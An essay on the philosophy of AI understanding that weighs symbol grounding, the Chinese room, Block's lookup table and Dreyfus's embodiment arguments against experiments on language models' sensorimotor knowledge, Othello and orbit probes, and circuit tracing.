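But the octopus has never met a bear, and if A and B never discussed bears, it has never read about them either. If it fails, we can't tell whether it needed contact with bears or just more text about them. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on survival guides, news reports of attacks and hikers' arguments about pepper spray.

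### Thinking without senses

Chalmers challenges the premise that thought requires the senses. He imagines a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a similar case, a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that he felt nothing. Avicenna argued that this man would still affirm his own existence. The man is not quite a pure thinker, because he could see if somebody uncovered his eyes.

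Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a pure thinker, such as an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He holds that what we can conceive of is possible unless there is a specific reason it isn't. One such reason would be that all concepts are partly sensory. Another would be that all thought depends on the thinker's surroundings or on bodily action. Chalmers accepts that each claim may be true of some thoughts but sees little evidence that it is true of all. For example, the concept of red is probably partly sensory, but the concept of two probably isn't.

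A pure thinker could also think about itself ("I think, therefore I am"). It could wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts, or whether the world contains quantities related by certain laws. But it could not fully grasp concepts such as red, loud or painful, or know how to ride a bicycle. It might understand space only as mathematics. It could think of water or Barack Obama only by description, such as "whatever has these properties".

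Language would make some of these thoughts possible. A pure thinker that could read and write could learn the name "Obama" and think about him much as most people do, who know him only from the news. The name reached them through a chain of speakers that began with Obama himself. Chalmers thinks the same could hold for "water". The thinker's grasp of "red" would still be incomplete, like that of somebody who has read everything about colour but never left a black-and-white room.

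Harnad's followers can object to the first step of this argument. When we imagine a system thinking about prime numbers, we imagine that its symbols already mean numbers, and Harnad's question is how they could. Chalmers calls his own arguments "far from conclusive", and he does not claim that language models think. Still, Harnad's exemption for function words helps Chalmers. If the word "if" needs only rules for its use, perhaps "two" does as well, and then arithmetic needs no senses. That would refute the premise that all thought needs senses, but it would not show that a word like "cat" can have meaning without them.

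### Meaning through history and function

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Mollo and Millière argue that a network's internal states can refer to things in the world through their causal history and their function. A fuel gauge, for comparison, can indicate how much petrol is in a tank without any experience of petrol. Its needle varies with the amount of fuel and has the function of indicating it, so the needle can be wrong. Tree rings vary with rainfall, but they are not about rain and cannot be wrong about it, because nothing gave them the function of recording it.

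On this view, a state inside a language model could be about ice if it varies with the facts about ice and training preserved it for that reason. People who saw ice floating wrote that it floats, so the text carries information about ice. A critic can reply that the state's only job is to predict the word "floats". This is a reasonable objection for the first stage of training, which rewards matching the text even where the text is false. It is less convincing for fine-tuning, when raters prefer true answers or a program checks whether code works, because training then favours states that help the model get things right.

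Harnad answers that indirect grounding depends on someone else's direct grounding. The writers and raters have seen ice, but the model has only their words and judgments. He would say the same about Chalmers's chain of speakers, since it starts with people who met Obama.

People depend on such chains too. Hardly anyone who talks about quarks has detected one. Harnad can reply that these people have directly grounded many other words, from which "quark" inherits some grounding, whereas a text-only model has directly grounded none. The disagreement is therefore about whether a speaker needs some direct links of its own or whether links through other people are enough. In Harnad's dictionary example, direct links seem obviously necessary, but partly because nobody corrects the learner's mistakes. If a Chinese speaker corrected her, she would have an indirect link to the world that the dictionary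 lacks.

### Adding pictures and sound

One reply is that many models now take in images and sound as well as text. In 1990, Harnad objected to an earlier version of this reply, from researchers who believed they could finish a symbolic program first and then attach cameras to it. He argued that most of the problem is working out which things in the camera's view the symbols refer to.

However, Harnad also suggested a solution in 1990. A neural network would receive sensory images together with their names, and learn which features separate one category from another. Training a network on captioned photographs comes quite close to that. He proposed testing whether a system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Systems can pass that test for some words before others, so by his standard engineers can add grounding bit by bit.

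In 2024 Harnad sets a stricter requirement for grounding. He calls Turing's test of conversation T2 and adds T3, in which a system must also match what people can do in the physical world, with its words tied to those abilities. A model that labels photographs of cats is far from passing T3. Harnad treats a system that has not reached T3 as ungrounded, which seems too strict. Passing T3 would be good evidence of grounding, but a person who has never been able to move would fail it, and nobody thinks such a person's words are meaningless.

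Harnad also holds that it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat, and that even T3 could not test for this feeling. This objection concerns consciousness rather than grounding, so giving a system a camera would not answer it.

Chalmers asks why a camera should make any difference. A computer receives both pictures and text as strings of binary numbers, and software can turn a picture into a text that contains the same information. If a picture can give a model a concept of red, it is hard to see why the equivalent text could not. He considers three answers: neither can, both can, or only pictures can because they play a different role in the system. He leans towards the view that both can.

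He also expects senses to add little to a powerful model's performance on written questions if the text version contains the same information. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image training on law exams and other standardised tests, and the scores were usually the same or very close. But such exams rarely test knowledge of how things look or feel, so the scores are poor evidence of whether a model lacks something without senses.

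### Experiments on colour, smell and movement

In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) suggests comparing the internal representations of models trained only on text with those of models that also have some sensory input. If the representations do not measurably differ, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the concepts being compared. Chalmers reports that Pavlick and others have made this comparison for colours and spatial directions, and found that the two kinds of model arrange them in nearly the same way. In such an arrangement, orange would lie between red and yellow, and north opposite south.

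This evidence concerns how colours relate to one another, not what any of them looks like, and it compares one kind of model with another rather than with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reviews such work and says, more cautiously, that models can recover "aspects" of colour structure from text. Even so, a text-trained model that represents these relations correctly may need very little else to use them. Chalmers cites work in which brief further training was enough to adapt a text model's representations for controlling a body.

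*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature Human Behaviour*) is the largest comparison of language models with people. It uses about 4,400 English words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven of the scales measure properties not directly related to the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is or whether it stands for something good or bad. Six measure how far people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five measure how far they experience it by using a particular part of the body. The human ratings came from two earlier projects, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

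Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, four times each. Questions about the senses produced replies that the models had no body, so the researchers asked instead how far "human beings" experience each thing. They then checked whether a model's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings less than those people's ratings agreed with one another. The table counts the scales on which they found no credible evidence of lower agreement.

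| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

This pattern is what a believer in grounding would expect. The comparison is also fairly lenient, because people's ratings vary a good deal. A model that gives roughly the average rating can match each person's ratings more closely than people match each other's, as all four models did on the scale from bad to good.

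The averaged ratings show that the gap can narrow quickly. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports how closely the models' ranking of the words matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For vision, the figure was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions with the foot or leg, it rose from 0.38 to 0.58. On the scale from bad to good, both models were above 0.9.

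Xu and colleagues link this improvement to images, which were part of GPT-4's training but not GPT-3.5's. In the 2025 article, they measured how strongly each scale correlates with vision in people's ratings. The strength of this correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 across the 18 scales, and about 26% in the same comparison of Gemini with PaLM.

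That is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not published, and several other results don't fit the explanation well. Gemini was also trained on images, as well as video, yet it fell short on all six senses, including vision. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 matched people on taste, which it could hardly have learned from photographs. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so training on images can't explain its performance.

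Xu and colleagues give two possible explanations for the weak results for movement. Representing kicking properly may require having kicked something, or people may write too little about their leg movements to provide enough data. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* offers some support for the second explanation. Further training on some of the human sensorimotor ratings substantially improved models' performance. This training gave the models no senses, only more testimony from people who have them, so it is another case of indirect grounding.

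Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. This shows that language can supply a lot of what sight would normally provide. The studies are weaker evidence about text-only models, because blind people can touch, hear and feel warmth. Some of their words are therefore linked directly to the world, and "red" can get some of its meaning from those words. In this they resemble the woman who learned about zebras from a friend. A text-only model has no directly linked words to build on, so it is more like the learner with no first language.

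*The Grounding Gap* uses a more open-ended task than rating. It repeats two experiments in which people had listed the properties that an abstract concept brings to mind, giving the same task to 21 language models. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. The researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models related to the senses, internal states and social life. So the models may have information about how people experience a concept but not use it as people do when listing its properties.

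### Which predictions have come true

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on a language model from 2019, which failed. A text-only model of the DeepSeek-V3 generation will tell someone to back away slowly and hold up the sticks to look bigger, which is roughly what a park ranger would say. This counts against the prediction as they illustrated it, but survival guides commonly give the same advice, so it doesn't show how the model would handle something its training text did not cover. The catapult would be a better test if A's design had an unusual fault, such as a sling that catches on the frame, and the model had to find it from the description alone. Failure would fit their prediction, but it would fit a general weakness with new problems equally well. We could attribute the failure to a lack of grounding only if the model did worse on new problems about coconuts than on equally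 new problems about, say, contract law.

The evidence for limits on sensory knowledge is stronger. Models trained on text did worse on the senses and on movement, as the argument implied, and in 2026 they still describe abstract concepts differently from people. But the gap in the ratings narrowed greatly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Xu and colleagues accept that a system might, in the limit, get this kind of knowledge from language alone, and object mainly that learning this way is inefficient. So this looks like a practical limit, which matters more in work that relies on the senses or movement, such as making perfume or teaching dance, than in accounting.

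These results don't settle whether a model's word "water" is about water. Mollo and Millière can say that it is, if the right training produced the states behind it. Harnad can deny this until the system interacts with water itself, and on Bender and Koller's definition no amount of text will ever be enough. They could all keep these positions even if a model never gave a wrong answer about water.

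## Whether performance without understanding must fail somewhere

In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules that never produce a wrong answer. People sometimes cite the room as a reason to expect machines to fail at something, but that would require assuming that performance without understanding must fail somewhere, which contradicts the example.

### Searle's premises and two replies

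The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The first premise covers any system because, according to strong AI, carrying out the right steps is enough for understanding. An English speaker who carries out those steps with a pencil should therefore understand too.

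According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of what runs the program, like the processor in a computer. The whole system also includes the rule book, the stored characters and his notes, and it may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, since "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). Yet he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

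This answer assumes that if anything in Searle's head understood Chinese, Searle would know about it. The philosopher David Cole doubts that. If somebody asks in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what they had for breakfast, the reply won't describe Searle. A program could even answer Chinese questions as one character and Korean questions as another, and the first character could deny knowing any Korean. Cole concludes that any mind that understood the questions would be distinct from Searle's, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against such a mind. This doesn't show that one exists.

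We may also feel that nothing in the room could understand because we picture a man with a book. A language model with a trillion parameters, if it uses them all, performs about a trillion multiplications for each token. At one a second, Searle would need more than 30,000 years to produce his first token. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare his argument to waving a magnet, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot be electromagnetic. Searle can reply that going faster adds no meaning to the symbols, but then he is relying on a general claim that symbol manipulation never produces meaning, which the picture of the room no longer supports.

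According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but one with cameras, wheels and arms could. Searle answers by imagining that he also receives a tape of digits from a video camera. He doesn't know where the digits come from, so he has more symbols to process and still no idea what they mean. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that symbols might get their meaning from the right kind of causal connection to the world, and that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is not the right kind. Like the dispute over symbol grounding, this one depends on which links to the world a symbol needs to have meaning.

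Both sides take the room's answers to be perfect, so the argument predicts no limit on capability, whichever of them is right.

### The premise that would yield a limit

A critic who infers a limit on performance from a lack of understanding must also assume that a system without understanding has to make mistakes somewhere, most likely on unusual cases. Searle's Chinese room can't support this assumption, because the room lacks understanding and never makes mistakes. Anyone who cites the room to show that machines don't understand, and then says that their lack of understanding will show up in their mistakes, is using "understand" in two senses.

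Mitchell and Krakauer come close to the premise when they call unpredictable errors and poor generalisation key indicators that earlier AI systems lacked understanding. They take understanding to mean having concepts, which are internal models that include knowledge of causes and let people predict, generalise and explain from little data. Gary Marcus similarly traces the failures of language models to "a lack of cognitive models of the world" (quoted in *Against LLM Reductionism*). The premise is plausible in this functional sense of understanding. A driver who has only memorised what to do in a list of road conditions won't know how to handle wet leaves if they aren't on the list, but a driver who knows why tyres grip the road can work it out.

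But even in this sense, the premise isn't true by definition, because a large enough system of correlations might do the same job as a causal model.

A follower of Searle might argue that understanding must improve performance, or evolution would not have produced it. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, natural selection cannot favour a creature that understands over one that behaves exactly like it without understanding. Searle's follower could answer that understanding is how brains produce intelligent behaviour. Even if so, machines could produce the same behaviour in another way, and their lack of understanding would not limit their performance.

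### The stochastic parrot

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without reference to what the words mean. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) linked this criticism to performance, noting that the best models of the time wrote fluently but kept lapsing into the kind of incoherence one would expect from a stochastic parrot. But it said it might be premature to doubt that future models could understand.

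People now use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for several different claims, which the forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* tries to separate. Experiments can count against the claim that a model's competence is brittle pattern-matching, but no experiment on a model's behaviour could count against the claim that it lacks some non-computational ingredient. The post also reports that Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, has since written that "AI systems", which she distinguishes from language models, are not stochastic parrots.

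A closely related claim to brittleness is that language models only interpolate, filling the gaps between examples they have seen. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objects that it is hard to say what this means outside toy cases. Text varies in so many ways at once that almost every new input lies outside the range of the training examples. A critic therefore needs to describe the simple mechanism a model supposedly uses, and the simplest possible one is a list of answers.

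### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses only by looking up stored replies. A large and clever team writes a sensible reply to everything a judge might say, and the machine finds the conversation so far and sends the reply stored for it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports a consensus among philosophers that this machine, now known as Blockhead, would not be intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Unlike Searle's conclusion, Block's allows a computer to be intelligent if it processes information in the right way.

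As long as a conversation stays within the length the team planned for, Blockhead handles strange remarks as well as ordinary ones, because each has its own entry. So it isn't a logical truth that a system without understanding must fail somewhere.

The table's size still supports a weaker claim, that no table covering every conversation could physically be built. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 tokens, so the table needs about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ entries. Most of those conversations are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations would remain, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. By comparison, Google's PaLM 2 has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, according to Millière and Buckner.

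No model of that size can store a separate reply to every conversation. To reply sensibly to nearly all of them, it would have to work out most of its replies from rules that each cover many cases. A system of realistic size without such rules must fail on most conversations that nobody anticipated. This version of the critics' premise is sound, but it applies only to systems that do little more than store and retrieve.

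Whether language models are like that is an empirical question. Neural networks can certainly memorise. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned labels that the experimenters had assigned at random to huge numbers of examples, so there was no rule to find. They propose treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models, to be given up only if the evidence counts against it. They think the evidence does count against it, because models can blend patterns from their training data into new text.

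### Whether a system's origin is part of the evidence

Chen and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that current language models have general intelligence, put much more weight on behaviour. In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, they say that we infer other people's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads to verify it, and that we should do the same with machines.

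The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in a comment on the same site that this is an inference to the best explanation, which has to take account of everything we know, including how the system came about. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that many people had worked hard at making convincing fakes. Similarly, a person's good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence if the person may have been looking things up on a phone.

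Simple arithmetic shows why he is right about that much. Suppose students who know chemistry have a 90% chance of a top mark, and students who don't have a 1% chance. A top mark then multiplies the odds that a student knows chemistry by 90. But if half of the students who don't know chemistry saw the answers beforehand, their group's chance of a top mark is about 50%, and the mark multiplies the odds by less than two. A language model trained on much of the internet may well have seen the answers, a problem called contamination.

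The same arithmetic also limits Maudlin's objection. A system's origin matters because it can make another explanation for its performance more likely, and testers can often check that explanation. If they write new questions and the model still does well, it is less likely to be relying on a hidden answer sheet. This would not satisfy Maudlin. When asked whether he would ever count a very different system as intelligent based on its output alone, he said no, because the lookup table shows that output isn't enough. He thinks the process must be "appropriately similar" to ours. But he concedes that we don't know how our own process works, so it is hard to say what would be similar enough.

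He also dismisses the point about size, because he thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output can fit inside the visible universe. This argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

Vannacci (2026) takes a stricter view in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that nobody fully understands how human minds work, but people designed language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He holds that this principle is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to invoke intelligence as well. To establish artificial general intelligence, in his view, someone would have to show that the system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

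No physical system could meet that requirement once people understood the system well enough. If neuroscientists eventually explained everything people do in terms of neurons, people would fail Vannacci's test too. He could exempt people because we get our concept of intelligence from them, but then the test would only show which systems we understand, not which are intelligent.

Developers also know less about the mechanism than Vannacci suggests. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, developers know the hardware, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the training objective, but they don't know what procedure the billions of parameters carry out. They regularly fail to predict what a new model will be able to do.

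### What "token prediction" leaves out

"Token prediction" names a task that a network can learn to do in many ways. A network might predict that "408" follows "17 × 24 =" because it has stored that product or because it multiplies the numbers. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that developers build and train models for this task but argues that the task alone doesn't explain the output.

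In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability because a less abstract description of it leaves the ability out. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain can think even though it is a collection of firing neurons. To conclude that a system lacks an ability, we also need evidence that systems of that kind can't have it. Minsky and Papert provided such evidence when they proved what small-patch detectors could not do, but saying that a language model "only predicts tokens" doesn't prove that it lacks an ability.

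Cappelen and Dever's "just an X" fallacy is much the same, but Millière and Buckner draw a more practical lesson from it, that researchers should look at what trained models have learned, because the architecture and the training objective often can't settle the matter. Keller and Eisenmann add a comparison with evolution, whose objectives amount to survival and reproduction, yet which produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. The comparison shows that a simple objective can lead to complicated processing, but not that it did so in a language model.

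One reading of the slogan, that a model prepares only for the next word, can be tested directly. Such a model could rhyme only by finding a word that fits when it reached the end of the line. Keller and Eisenmann describe 2025 work by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, who found that a language model writing a poem identified candidate rhymes before it started the new line. The model still produced one token at a time, but it was preparing for tokens several words ahead.

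### A board inside a network

The board game Othello gives researchers a cleaner test than language, because they know exactly what a good internal model would contain. Players take turns to place discs and flip any of the opponent's discs they have trapped. Several groups have trained networks on lists of moves alone, then trained a probe, a small second model, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes could recover the board. In a 2022 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues also altered the board encoded inside their network, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

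These results support the view that the network learned a compact, general mechanism. A network that had only memorized which moves tend to follow which would not need to represent the board. Tracking the discs allows a network to handle games that nobody has played before.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used another test and reached a less favourable conclusion. They point out that a probe may recover several kinds of information from a network without showing which kind the network relies on. So they examined how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task, reasoning that its guesses would reveal its assumptions. They randomly labelled every board position 0 or 1 and trained the network further on a small sample. A network that relies on board positions should give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same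 position, and should often give different labels when the positions differ.

The Othello networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs on them differed. That is enough for predicting a legal move, which is the task they trained on, but not for a new task such as counting discs to see who is ahead. This evidence favours narrower rules, but it is compatible with the probes' success, since a network can encode the whole board and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns something new.

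### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment is about planets. They simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict where each planet would be next. It did so accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network had picked up anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small set of examples to report the force on a planet. Its answers were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted the answers, they got a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned "piecemeal heuristics".

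This is the strongest evidence here that excellent predictions can come from rules that fail when the task changes. Across the experiments, networks that did better on the test of assumptions also did better at learning new tasks that depended on the same underlying world model.

But the failure depends heavily on how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of it to the software that turned positions into tokens. The software cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random vector, so neighbouring points began as unrelated symbols. Training only partly repaired this. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates back from the vectors, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances this poorly will struggle to learn a law that depends on them.

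Liu and colleagues made three changes. They fed in the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors, and shortened the stretch of past positions it could see. The last change follows from the physics. For a planet at position r(t) around a sun of mass M, Newton's laws give, for a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt².

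The next position depends only on the present one and the one before. When given a long history of positions, the network instead fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. When given a short history, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

So this was not a limit on transformers or on learning by prediction, but it does show that accurate prediction doesn't automatically produce the most useful mechanism. Kepler's ellipse is a compact and general way to predict where a planet goes next, but it doesn't give the force acting on the planet. Liu and colleagues argue that their changes build in very little physics, but they knew which law they were looking for. The developer of a model trained on the whole internet has no such guide to what to change.

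### Tracing steps inside a language model

The networks in these experiments were small and specialised, so they are indirect evidence about models like Claude. Researchers have begun to examine language models directly with a method called circuit tracing. It groups the activity of many artificial neurons into features, each of which ideally corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "Texas". It then traces how the features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

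Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. As Keller and Eisenmann describe the result, the model first got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. It combined two facts, whereas a system that only repeated word patterns might have produced "Austin" because the word often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". A procedure for combining facts could also answer questions that appear nowhere in the model's training data. The result is evidence that the model has a general mechanism, though one traced answer doesn't show how widely the model uses it.

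Experiments on simpler commands suggest that networks can move from narrow rules towards general ones. In a test called SCAN, networks have to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions, including commands that combine familiar words in new ways. Early networks often failed, but Millière and Buckner report that many later transformers achieved good to perfect scores on tests of this type. In one study they cite, further training after a network was already accurate on its training data led it to process sentences in a more tree-like way, with phrases nested inside phrases, and it then did much better on new sentences.

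Circuit tracing has so far explained only some kinds of prompt, because people cannot interpret some of the features it finds. Its successes may make models look more systematic than they are, since a two-step inference is easier to recognise than a collection of special cases. A model could easily combine facts about cities by a general procedure but rely on many separate rules for orbits. A critic who predicts failure on unusual problems would then be right about some subjects and wrong about others, and would need evidence about each subject to tell which.

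## Whether intelligence needs a body and practical skill

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that digital computers fall short of people more because they lack a body than because they lack a mind. He allowed that someone could in principle build an intelligent artificial agent with a body, if its parts were sufficiently like a human being's. He was criticizing digital computers, and in practice the programs of the time, which applied explicit rules to explicit facts.

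If he was right that intelligence needs a body, a system that only reads and writes should go wrong at desk work as well as at physical tasks.

### The assumptions Dreyfus attacked

Dreyfus began criticising AI in the early 1960s, while he was teaching at MIT. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, later hired him to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), he decided that they had shown computers could solve certain kinds of problem, but had given no sign of insight into intelligence itself. He said so in a report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). The 1972 book went further and named four assumptions behind the field's optimism:

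- Biological: the brain works with something like on-off switches, as a digital computer does.
- Psychological: the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
- Epistemological: people could state everything they know in formal terms, whether or not they think in those terms.
- Ontological: the world consists of independent facts, so a separate symbol can stand for each one.

Dreyfus held that AI needed at least one of these assumptions to be true, and that researchers treated them as certain when they were only hypotheses. The biological and psychological assumptions matter less than the others because they are about how people work, and a computer might still match people by different means even if both were false. Few researchers still believed the biological assumption by 1972.

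Dreyfus's case against the epistemological assumption starts from the difference between knowing that and knowing how. Someone who knows that the brake is the middle pedal can say so, but knowing how to drive is a skill, and an experienced driver mostly sizes up the traffic and acts without going through any rules. Dreyfus traced the urge to turn skill into statements back to Plato, who, as Dreyfus read him, denied that a cook who goes by taste has any knowledge. Leibniz later proposed writing down the unwritten skills of every trade, because he thought practice was "just another theory more complex and particular".

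Programmers in the 1980s tried something like this with expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supplied. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) explains that these programs often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense, which they never put into the rules. Dreyfus would have expected this, because if skilled people don't use rules, the rules they give when asked will be something like those taught to beginners.

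But a skill that nobody can put into words may still have an exact description. Cyclists don't solve equations, yet equations describe how steering keeps a bicycle upright, and a robot could use them. So the fact that experts don't follow rules is evidence against the psychological assumption but not the epistemological one. To argue against the epistemological assumption, Dreyfus needed a reason why no rules could reproduce the skill, even rules that no human had ever followed.

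### Betting on a horse

His reason was that a rule-based program cannot identify which facts matter. AI researchers call a closely related difficulty the frame problem. In its narrow form, the problem is how a robot keeps its internal picture of the world up to date. When it moves a cup, it has to change the cup's recorded position without rechecking the colour of the walls. In its wider form, the problem is how to pick out the few relevant facts without going through all the others.

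Dreyfus's example is a program that bets on horses. It has four options.

1. It can check every fact that might affect the race. The list has no end, so the program never places a bet.
2. It can check a fixed list, such as the horse's age, the jockey and past results. Then it will miss the horse that is allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey who has just had a fight with the owner.
3. It can sample at random from the facts it would otherwise leave out. But a programmer must first have listed those facts, or at least the kinds of fact to sample from.
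4. It can use another program to pick out the relevant facts. That program also has to tell what is essential from what isn't, so it needs a third program, and so on until a programmer steps in and draws the distinction.

The facts also depend on one another. A horse's allergy to goldenrod matters only if goldenrod is flowering near the track, which depends on the season and the groundskeeper. This is a problem for the ontological assumption, because no fact on the list has a fixed importance.

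Dreyfus says people can take account of such possibilities because they hold them on the "fringes of consciousness" without examining each one. This describes the ability but doesn't explain it. He also concedes that a program with a fixed list might do better than the average handicapper. The program would sometimes pick the wrong horse because of something missing from its list, but most people at the track haven't heard about the jockey's quarrel either. The example therefore shows that such a program will have gaps, but not whether they would be worse than ours.

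In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author on the perceptron theorem, accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to think that none could. This is a strong objection to any claim about every possible program. The regress in the fourth option begins only if relevance has to come from a rule that somebody wrote down.

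### What learned networks escape

Nobody has to write that rule for a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that any part of its input can affect the output, by an amount that depends on the rest of the input. If a language model was trained on enough text about allergies and racing, the word "goldenrod" in a note about a horse can change its prediction, even though no programmer planned for it.

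Networks also handle a problem of circularity that Dreyfus raised in 1965. A word's meaning depends on its context, which is made of other words whose meanings are also unsettled. A program that must fix each word's meaning before using it would go round in a circle. Dreyfus thought people avoid this by leaving meanings vague until a decision requires more precision. A language model does something similar when it adjusts its vector for "bat" to fit the preceding words.

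Dreyfus came close to anticipating this. His 1965 report quotes the engineer Claude Shannon asking whether anyone could design a computer that naturally worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Later, he and his brother Stuart contrasted two traditions in AI. One took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic, while the other simulated neurons, took learning as its model and relied on statistics. Dreyfus grew more sympathetic to neural networks, but with one large reservation. A network that learns from examples has to treat some new cases as similar to old ones, and he doubted that it would recognize the same similarities as people unless it shared their needs and had a body like theirs.

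So networks avoid his objection to rules, but not his point about bodies. Text has probably helped them more than he expected, because people's writing shows which similarities matter to them. Part of the relevance problem also remains, because a network can weigh only what is in its input. If nobody has mentioned the jockey's quarrel, an agent has to think of asking the stable staff, a practical weakness that people share.

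### Three jobs for a body

"Intelligence needs a body" can mean at least three things:

- Acquiring intelligence: nothing can become generally intelligent unless it has, or once had, a body to learn with.
- Exercising intelligence: nothing can think intelligently unless a body is taking part at the time.
- Physical tasks: a body is necessary for work such as plumbing, and for nothing else.

Chen and colleagues think that current language models have general intelligence. In a paragraph that Will Conner quotes in a comment on Daily Nous, they reject the objection that intelligence requires a body. They offer four cases: Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech; a brain kept alive in a vat; a disembodied alien communicating by radio; and an entity that answers every question accurately but never moves. They argue that we would call all four intelligent,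 and that motor abilities are therefore separable from general intelligence.

| Case | Is a body necessary to acquire intelligence? | Is a body necessary to exercise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking | No evidence, since he grew up able to move | Evidence that little movement is necessary, though he kept his senses and a living body |
| Brain in a vat | Relevant only if the brain never had a body | A counterexample, if the case is possible and the vat doesn't simulate a body |
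| Alien on the radio | Depends on how the alien became intelligent | A counterexample, if the case is possible |
| Entity that only answers | Says nothing about how it became able to answer | A counterexample, if the case is possible |

Hawking is the only real case, and his case is not evidence about how intelligence is acquired. The imaginary cases show that having a body isn't part of what "intelligent" means, but they can't show that a bodiless thing could become able to answer every question, because they assume one that already can.

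Conner makes a similar complaint. He says that people who think general intelligence requires a body believe this because a system has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not because they think bodies are metaphysically special. He also thinks Chen and colleagues are unfair to accuse these critics of bias towards humans, since many of them would readily call some molluscs intelligent. A brain in a vat may seem intelligent to us, he adds, but the question was whether it has *general* intelligence, which could require more.

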